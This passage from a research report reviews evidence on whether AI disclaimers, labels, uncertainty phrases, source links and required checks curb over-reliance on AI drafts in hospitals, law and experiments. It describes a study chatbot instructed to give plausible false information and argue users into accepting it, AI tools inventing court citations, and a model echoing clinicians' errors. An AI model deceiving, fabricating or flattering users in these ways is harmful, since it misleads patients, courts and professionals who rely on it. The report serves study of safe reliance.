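The doctor who opened the tool already knows that AI wrote the draft. A label might remind her if she has stopped thinking about it, but it gives her no new information. Participants in the experiments above received text or advice that someone else had obtained, and they usually learned its source only from the researchers' label. Their small reactions therefore probably overstate how much the same label would affect the doctor.

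Labels also seem to have more effect when they distinguish one text from another. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that presented human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either people or AI. Attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of the two. Altay and Gilardi cite a similar result for news, where an AI label lowered the rated accuracy of headlines by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only AI labels and by 3.63 points when they saw both AI and human ones. Inside a drafting tool, every draft comes from AI, so the label doesn't help users tell one draft from another.

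Without a label, a colleague who receives the text later may have no way of knowing that AI wrote it. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read 60 research summaries, 15 written by people and 45 by recent AI models. They identified 49.3 per cent of the AI summaries as AI-written, but also mistook 37.6 per cent of the human ones for AI. These subject experts were therefore only slightly better than chance at recognising AI text.

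Suppose a partner in a law firm receives 100 memos from junior lawyers, who used AI for 30 of them. Three of the AI memos and three of the other 70 contain a serious error. Without labels, the partner has to treat every memo as having a 6 per cent chance of a serious error. With reliable labels, she knows that the chance is 10 per cent for an AI memo and about 4 per cent for the rest, and she can divide her time accordingly. If both groups had the same error rate, the labels would not help her decide which memos to check, though they might remind her to look for court cases that the AI invented.

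This benefit depends on someone adding the label honestly and on the label staying with the text. Professionals have a reason to leave it off. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust whether or not people already suspected it. A junior lawyer who labels her memo may lose some of the partner's confidence, while a colleague who used the same tool without disclosing it does not.

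A disclosure may also lower the partner's opinion of the junior lawyer without leading the partner to look up the cases in the memo. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read a text, rated its fictitious author, learned how much of it AI had generated or edited, and rated the author again. This design measures what readers think of the author, not whether they check the text.

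## Field studies, court records and surveys of professional use

Hospitals have the most detailed records of what professionals do with AI drafts at work. Their software logs whether a clinician starts from the draft, how long she takes and what she sends. Unlike any experiment on disclaimers so far, the logs cover real patients over several weeks. But nobody planted errors in these drafts, so researchers can't tell from the logs how many errors clinicians missed.

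### Draft replies in hospitals

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Most were simulations, but some were live pilots, including those by English and colleagues and by Afshar and colleagues. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of such drafts at UC San Diego Health. Fifty-two physicians volunteered, and the researchers randomly chose which of them received drafts three weeks before the others. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks.

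| Live study | Staff with access | Drafts used | Editing and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 119 clinicians and assistants | 12% | None listed by Hu and colleagues |
| Afshar | 27 physicians, later joined by 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% | 2.6% of drafts used with little or no editing |
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 clinicians | 20% for the average clinician | No significant change in time |
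| Tai-Seale and colleagues | 52 physicians, compared with 70 others | Not reported | Reading time up 21.8%, reply time unchanged, replies 17.9% longer |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 100 clinicians | 58% | Total time about the same with a draft as with a blank reply |

The rates of use are less comparable than they look. Stanford's 20 per cent is an average of individual clinicians' rates, and some clinicians answered very few messages. Garcia and colleagues report that the average clinician used 8.6 of 59.4 available drafts, which is about 14 per cent of all drafts. Pharmacists in primary care used 44 per cent, while physicians and advanced practitioners in the same division used 15 per cent. In Afshar's study the rate doubled after nurses joined, which may reflect the change in users more than any growth in trust.

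The Dutch rate of 58 per cent counts every reply that began from a draft, including those in which the clinician then deleted nearly all of it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues estimate that clinicians kept a meaningful part of the draft in 227 of these 529 replies, or about a quarter of all 919 replies. Even this estimate depends on how overlap is measured. For the other 302 replies, the median overlap with the draft is 1 per cent by one standard measure of shared words and 58 per cent by another.

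In San Diego, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds per message in the group that received drafts first. Physicians may have been taking more care, but they also had a draft to read as well as the patient's message, and five seconds isn't long. The measurement also covered only the time between when a physician last selected the message and when she began a reply. If she left the message to open an old note and then came back, the timing probably restarted, so the figure would omit the time spent on the one check that the ibuprofen draft needs.

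Dutch clinicians took a median of 53 seconds to start a reply when they kept a meaningful part of an AI-generated draft, and 34 seconds when they started from a blank page. With a draft, they then spent 14 seconds less on writing. They chose when to use a draft, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of message they used drafts for.

### Why low use and heavy editing can hide missed errors

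Clinicians sometimes make important corrections to these drafts. In one San Diego example, the draft offered to prescribe a dose that the pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the friendly opening but replaced the offer with a question about side effects, because the dose was high. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a draft for a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested a change of diet, but her physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

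Such examples show that some clinicians review drafts critically. They can't show how often review fails, because a failure looks like an ordinary message in the log. Suppose a hospital generates 1,000 drafts, 100 of them with a serious error. Clinicians use 200 drafts and edit 190 of them. They choose well, so only 12 of the 200 contain a serious error. If they correct four of the 12, roughly the success rate of the physicians in Biro's simulation, eight patients receive a wrong reply, compared with none if they correct all 12. The hospital's log would contain the same figures in both cases, with 20 per cent of drafts used and 95 per cent of those edited.

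Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues go too far when they take the varied editing in their study as a sign of safe use, because they didn't check the accuracy of the messages clinicians sent. The software prevented anyone from sending a draft immediately, which gave clinicians a chance to review it but didn't ensure that they reviewed it well.

The Dartmouth researchers have far more data, with 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. They compared AI replies with the physicians' and found that the AI often wrote too much, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions. Because they treated the physicians' replies as the standard, the comparison can't detect the physicians' own mistakes, but it does suggest that omissions are common in drafts. They left measuring how long doctors spend on editing for future work.

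All three hospitals in the detailed studies gave clinicians some introduction to the tool, but none of the studies compared different kinds of notice. The San Diego hospital handed out a tip sheet, and the Dutch hospital gave access only to clinicians who had completed an online course. The Dutch clinicians used drafts more often than Stanford's, but we can't tell whether the course affected this, because only clinicians willing to take it got access, and the hospitals also differed in language, specialties and workload.

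San Diego came closest to repeating a notice. By default, its messages carried the AI label described earlier, which tells the patient that the named physician reviewed and edited the text. In one published example, the label appeared at the end of the draft before the physician had reviewed it. She might take it as a reminder to review and edit the draft, or as a formality that the software had already completed. Every physician with the tool had the same default, so the study can't separate the label's effect from that of the drafts.

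The pilots also provide little evidence about habituation. The Dutch clinicians sent about nine messages each in 16 weeks, a number that a doctor who handles forty drafts a day would pass in one morning. Nobody has published a count of the errors that doctors with that workload miss after a year.

### Court decisions on invented material

Court records document errors that got through, but seldom the drafts that someone checked properly. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of December 2025. The database had 1,455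 entries by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

Many of these cases involve no professional. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the English barrister Matthew Lee found a similar pattern among 38 British decisions, with 21 involving people representing themselves and 10 involving lawyers. He treats his count as a minimum.

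American entries that involve a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. We can't tell from this rise whether lawyers have become less careful, because nobody knows how many documents they drafted with AI. If they filed 100,000 such documents in 2025 and 300,000 in those months of 2026 (both invented figures), the rate would have fallen from 2.1 to 1.2 cases per thousand documents. The count also depends on opponents and judges noticing the false citation, on judges writing about it and on someone reporting the decision to Charlotin.

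Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research in which the number of court cases with AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Charlotin's database grew by about five entries a day both before and after mid-May, but new entries can be for old decisions. A fall in cases could mean that lawyers are checking more, or that judges no longer think every false citation deserves a written ruling.

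The lack of a comparison group is a greater problem for judging disclaimers. Most lawyers who used an ordinary chatbot presumably had a standing notice on the screen, so the database shows that such a notice doesn't prevent every error. But it omits lawyers who read the same notice, looked up the citations and deleted the false ones, so it can't show whether the notice prevented most errors or none.

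Researchers also cannot sort the cases by the notice each lawyer saw, because the entries have no field for warnings, and 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Coding errors are a smaller problem. A researcher at Stanford CIS (2025) examined 117 American entries for lawyers and other legal staff and had to remove only three, two because no lawyer was involved and one because it was a duplicate.

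### Lawyers who had reason to check

Individual cases are more useful for showing where the process from doubt to verification fails. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss a personal injury claim. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the court questioned these, the lawyers at first defended them and supplied supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for how they behaved after the citations were challenged.

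The lawyers in *Mata* said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. This doesn't excuse them, but it made checking harder than it would have been with a full database. A disclaimer telling them to verify the citations wouldn't have given them that access. They also received a much stronger warning than any disclaimer when their opponent said the cases couldn't be found, and they still went back to ChatGPT for proof.

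Willison (2025), who wrote about the case at the time, recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" other professionals, and calls that hope naive. The publicity resembled a one-time notice warning the whole profession, with a vivid example. It may have helped many lawyers, whose uneventful filings go unnoticed, but it clearly didn't reach or persuade them all.

A Louisiana lawyer made much the same mistake three years later, after a more specific warning. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that his law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief the lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

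The clerk's warning identified a type of error in that draft, so it was far more informative than "Claude can make mistakes". The lawyer acted on it, but he believed Claude's corrections were accurate and skipped the one step that could have shown otherwise. On 18 May 2026 the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice. A 20-hour course had not stopped wrong advice from lowering the scores of Qazi's physicians, so the shorter course may not be enough by itself.

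Lawyers still need to check the output of AI tools made for them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still produced false material at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, the assistant sold with Westlaw. The appeals court observed that the risk remains even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the tool. A familiar brand may weaken a disclaimer's effect, because lawyers have good reason to trust the publisher's ordinary database.

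Some cases have little to do with a lack of warning. A Colorado lawyer was already sceptical of the text before a hearing. He had checked it and discovered that his citations were false, but he did not tell the court and blamed an intern. Lee, who has read hundreds of decisions from other countries, sees no single explanation for the cases and lists misunderstanding of the tools, poor supervision, pressure to produce something impressive and, at worst, an intention to mislead. A better disclaimer might correct a misunderstanding, but it would do little about poor supervision.

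### What a general warning does for the organisation

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal case, gives organisations reason to be cautious about using disclaimers to limit their liability. The airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible.

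The case doesn't settle whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline, because the correct information was the actual rule on another page, not a warning beside the chatbot's answer. But that rule would have been more useful to the customer than a statement that chatbots make mistakes, and publishing it on the website did not protect the airline. Blanchard and colleagues read *Moffatt* together with the sanctions against lawyers and conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not just on whether they disclosed that it might be wrong.

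If the reasoning in *Moffatt* applied to the ibuprofen case, a hospital couldn't rely on the disclaimer under the message window to excuse a wrong reply. But *Moffatt* didn't decide that question, because it concerned a customer who used the chatbot directly, with no professional in between.

### What knowledge workers report about their own thinking

Hospital logs and court decisions do not show what professionals were thinking when they accepted a draft, so researchers have asked them. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported, for each one, whether they had thought critically, how much effort various kinds of thinking took compared with working without AI, and how confident they were in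 the AI and in their own ability.

Participants reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. They also said their work had shifted from producing material to checking it, fitting it into their own text and supervising the result.

A disclaimer that lowered confidence in AI might help if that confidence causes people to think less critically. The survey can't establish causation, because it measured confidence and critical thinking at one time and varied neither. The two could be linked because people trust AI most on routine tasks that need little thought. Spearing's experiments lowered trust in AI without significantly reducing the influence of a misleading text.

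Self-reports can also mislead, because a worker who overlooked an invented figure doesn't know she did and may sincerely describe her review as careful. Lee and Sarkar's participants sometimes confused an easier task with less critical thinking about it. Nobody compared their accounts with the finished work, so the survey measures how critical people felt, not how many errors they caught. Most of Biro's physicians considered the drafts safe to use after missing errors in them, which shows that the two can differ widely. Blanchard and colleagues likewise reject satisfaction and self-reported confidence as substitutes for measuring appropriate reliance.

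### What people do with text they have copied

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how 77 people from two universities behaved while working with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants had an average age of 22, and the researchers paid them 25 dollars each for about an hour and a half. They ranked equipment for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to defend it if challenged. A browser extension logged every click, scroll, copy and paste.

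For the article and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. The article summary contained 11 errors and the travel advice 20. The researchers divided the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups that were associated with high or low over-reliance.

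In the travel task, groups with high over-reliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the text afterwards. Groups with low over-reliance pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. In the article task, people who relied less on the chatbot tended to read the instructions and the article before using it.

Part of this association follows from how over-reliance was measured. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph without editing it also pastes every error in it, and the score counts those errors. The copying is therefore closer to an example of over-reliance than a cause of it. Liu and colleagues add that the 15-minute limit for each task, or a lack of interest, could have produced the same behaviour. The participants also had much less at stake than a doctor or lawyer, and less knowledge to help them spot errors.

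Nine participants in the ranking task paused, apparently in doubt, and then questioned the chatbot. A disclaimer is supposed to encourage that kind of response. One participant wrote afterwards that they had argued with the chatbot and that "it convinced me". Like the lawyer in Louisiana, these participants took their doubts back to the source of the error. The disclaimer "Check important info" includes no warning that another answer from the same chatbot isn't a check.

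The copying that Liu and colleagues recorded is relevant to where a disclaimer should go, although they did not study disclaimers. When users paste generated text elsewhere, a standing notice doesn't go with it. A disclaimer in the output would be copied with a whole paragraph if the user selected it too, and people who don't edit what they paste are the least likely to remove it.

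## Experiments on specific cues and required checks

A general disclaimer leaves the professional to work out which statement is wrong and how to check it. A specific cue marks the doubtful statement, or a kind of task the tool often fails at. A required check makes the professional take a step, such as giving her own answer or judging a source, before she can use the output. Most participants in experiments on these designs were crowdworkers or other members of the public, but some recent experiments included doctors.

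### Doubt expressed in the answer

A drafting tool could express uncertainty in the sentence itself, as in "I'm not sure, but ibuprofen should be safe for you". Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested phrases like this on 404 American crowdworkers, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look anything up. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI system. The researchers based these answers on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. Half of the answers opened with first-person uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but") for one of these groups and with impersonal uncertainty ("It's not clear, but") for another. The third group saw no expressions of uncertainty.

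First-person doubt raised the share of questions that people answered correctly from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent. With impersonal doubt the share was 67.9 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. The researchers also looked separately at the questions the AI had got right and wrong, but that analysis was exploratory and its estimates are less certain.

| What people saw | Correct answers when the AI was right | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
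|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

This experiment tested whether such cues help even when they don't indicate which answers are wrong, because the researchers chose at random which answers would contain phrases of doubt. People still rejected more of the wrong answers that contained them. They also rejected more of the right ones, by 3 percentage points with first-person doubt and by 12 with impersonal doubt. In the first-person group, sensitivity calculated from the table was about the same for answers with doubt (1.29) as for those without (1.26). In the impersonal group, it was lower with doubt (0.91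 against 1.18). The phrases therefore made people more suspicious of any answer that contained them, much as a general disclaimer should in theory.

The suspicion did some good because people could act on it. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1 per cent of the doubtful answers and 23.0 per cent of the others. This fits the idea that a disclaimer helps people who can check. A doctor could likewise check a doubtful sentence about ibuprofen if the older notes were available.

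Another worry is that unmarked statements will look safe, as the headlines without a warning did in Pennycook's experiments. The table shows no sign of this for wrong answers. People in the impersonal group rejected 32.8 per cent of the unmarked wrong answers, almost exactly the same as people who never saw any doubt, and people in the first-person group rejected 43.6 per cent. Perhaps occasional first-person doubt made people warier of the whole system. The result is only mildly reassuring, because each person saw just four doubtful answers and the doubt was random. If a tool's marks were usually justified, its users would have better reason to trust the unmarked statements.

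First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.25 without the doubt. No group did better than the people without AI, who answered 74.2 per cent of the questions correctly and spent less time on each than the people whose AI never expressed doubt. The AI was wrong half the time, which would make any design look bad. Still, people accepted about half of the wrong answers even when those answers began with an admission of doubt.

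### Matching the wording to the model's own confidence

If a tool expresses doubt at random, some of people's attention goes to checking correct answers. The probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers predict fairly well whether it is right, so a tool could use them to decide when to sound unsure. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 American adults recruited online. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. UC Irvine (2025) notes in its account of the study that chatbots such as ChatGPT did not automatically show users how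 confident they were.

In a second experiment, the explanations described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its real confidence. The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's probabilities. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy.

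This was a simulation, since nobody used a tool whose wording was reliable throughout. People using such a tool might learn to trust the wording and respond to it more strongly, or they might stop reading it.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's judgement but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Few participants knew the subjects, and they chose the model's answer in 82 per cent of their responses. Like Spearing's readers of the article on tax cuts, they could doubt the text but had no alternative to it. A doctor usually has one, so the same wording might help her more.

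The cue could still fail in a real draft for two reasons. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers, so a fluent paragraph may cancel the effect of a short "not sure". The model's confidence also depends on the information it received, so without the old note, its confidence in the ibuprofen dose might well be high.

Evidence that confidence cues help professionals comes mainly from the traffic-light trial with AI-trained physicians. That trial used other language models to rate the advice. This may be a more practical way to get a cue that tracks errors, though models with the same weakness will all miss the same errors.

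### Explanations, source links and contradictions

A link to a source lets readers check a statement themselves, regardless of the model's confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

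| What came with the answer | Correct answers when the AI was right | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. With sources, people followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers. This matters for professional drafts because they consist largely of connected, plausible explanation. A legal memo with links under each paragraph is closer to sources with an explanation (the last row of the table) than to sources alone (the third row).

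The better design depends on how often the tool is right. By these figures, if the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, people would give about 74 correct answers in 100 with both features and 69 with sources alone. With both features, they would also accept about one more of the tool's ten errors. Sources alone lead to more correct answers only if the tool is right less than about 57 per cent of the time. A hospital that cares far more about dangerous errors than about lost time might still choose sources alone.

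Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where sources were available. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who did not. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Because participants chose whether to click, some of the difference may come from the kind of person who clicks.

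Although the sources were real and mostly accurate, only 37 per cent of the people who opened one avoided the AI's wrong answer. The rest may have skimmed the page or missed the relevant line.

Expressions of doubt and links to sources might work better together. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot in which people opened the source for 70 per cent of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and for 30 per cent of the others. This would be a large effect on verification, but the pilot had only six participants. Its published rates also imply that people who had not opened the source accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant citation but only about 60 per cent of those with a relevant one, which is hard to explain.

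Some AI text contradicts itself, which can alert readers to errors without a designed cue. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations were contradictory. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3 per cent of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 16.7 per cent of those with a consistent one, although with only three contradictory explanations, those questions may have been easier to doubt. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This seems worth trying, since about 70 per cent of people accepted answers that the accompanying explanations contradicted. But highlighting would not help with a draft that is consistent and wrong, like the one about ibuprofen.

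### Telling users where a tool tends to fail

Developers who know a tool's weak points can describe them to users. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) tested this with 225 American crowdworkers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's answers, and one saw the answers plus a description whenever an item was of a type the AI often got wrong. Participants in this last group would typically read that the model was 20 per cent accurate for that type of item.

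Every participant who had the AI first read that it was 90 per cent accurate overall, although it was right on only 73 per cent of the items they saw. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing a one-time general statement with the same statement plus specific cues. The descriptions were good cues, because the AI got seven of the ten items with a description wrong but only one of the other 20. By Bayes' rule, a description multiplied the odds of an error by about six, much like the invented warning mark in the earlier example.

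Adding descriptions to the AI made no significant difference to crowdworkers' performance in any of the tasks, though with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Crowdworkers who had AI with descriptions did better than those without AI on the reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, the 95 per cent confidence interval) and on the birds (by 0 to 16 points). There was no significant difference on the satellite images, which people classified well without help. Cabrera and colleagues take this as partial support for the descriptions, but these comparisons with the group without AI mix the effect of the descriptions with the effect of having AI at all.

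People with descriptions relied more on the AI in all three tasks, and the researchers attribute some of the gain to this. Unmarked items did seem to look safer to them, and this was justified because the AI was correct on 19 of the 20. The same behaviour would do harm if the developer had overlooked a weak point. For example, a drafting tool that warns about drug doses but not about missing notes could make the doctor more comfortable with the parts of the reply that missing notes affect.

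The tasks also made it unusually easy to act on a warning. A crowdworker who distrusts the AI's verdict on a hotel review can pick the only other answer, but a lawyer who learns that a tool often misstates the reasons for a ruling still has to read the ruling. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions actionable, short and limited to common or serious failures, partly to avoid alert fatigue. Their crowdworkers saw ten descriptions in about 15 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how soon such fatigue would set in.

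### Answering first and checking the sources

Readers can ignore the cues in the designs so far, but they can't ignore cognitive forcing, which might make them answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with only showing people explanations of the AI's recommendations. The benefit went mainly to people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. People who dislike such effort, and who may be the most likely to approve a draft without checking it, benefited less.

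People in the experiment also tended to perform worse with the designs they trusted and liked more. A hospital that chose the drafting tool its clinicians preferred could therefore end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed cases better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But this average benefit combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, and Xu's physicians deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. The order may matter most in the few cases where the AI is wrong, which have little effect on an overall score.

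Having professionals answer first has a drawback if the tool can read their answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes simulations in which a language model received a case alone, with an expert clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, or with poor-quality suggestions. The researchers measured how far the model echoed the input it was given. A model that repeats a doctor's mistake gives her false confirmation, so a drafting tool should withhold her answer from the model until the model has written its own.

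*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding check in a study of professionals. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer unaided, then saw the AI's answer with passages from the textbooks and guidelines it had cited. They had to mark whether each passage supported the AI's answer before they could keep or change their original choice. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences, so the check took far less searching than it would in a clinic.

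The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. These losses were concentrated in the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong.

| Physician's judgement of the cited passages | Right answers kept against wrong AI advice | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| No passage supports the AI's answer | 23 of 25 | 2 |
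| At least one passage supports it | 8 of 23 | 15 |

These physicians had formed their own view and examined the evidence, which is what a disclaimer is meant to encourage. Yet in nearly half of these decisions, they concluded that a passage supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage on the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question. When physicians judged the passages unsupportive, they hardly ever gave up a right answer. Checking the passages therefore protected them only to the extent that they could distinguish relevant passages from conclusive ones.

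The figures can't show that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing might both rate the passage more favorably and switch answers. The numbers are also small, and no group saw the AI's answer without citations, or with citations but without having to rate them. Some of the overall gain could have come from a second look at the question. The study shows that serious over-reliance can persist despite a required check, but not whether the check reduced it.

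### When a required check becomes routine

People may still learn to complete a required step without thinking, and none of these experiments tested for this over weeks or months. Chanda's physicians finished in a single session of about 20 to 30 minutes, and even in that short time the researchers repeated the rating instruction above every passage to keep standards from drifting. In Vance's three-week experiment, students had to make a decision about every app and still grew less careful.

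The risk that a required check becomes a formality probably depends on what the check demands. A doctor can click "I have reviewed this draft" without reading it, so the click does little more than record who is responsible. A limited search found no trial comparing professionals who had to sign off on AI text with those who did not. A question that asks the doctor to name a safe painkiller for the patient is harder to answer without thinking about her. But it takes longer, and a doctor with forty messages waiting may resent it on the thirty that need no painkiller. Even a source check can become a habit of marking every passage as supportive.
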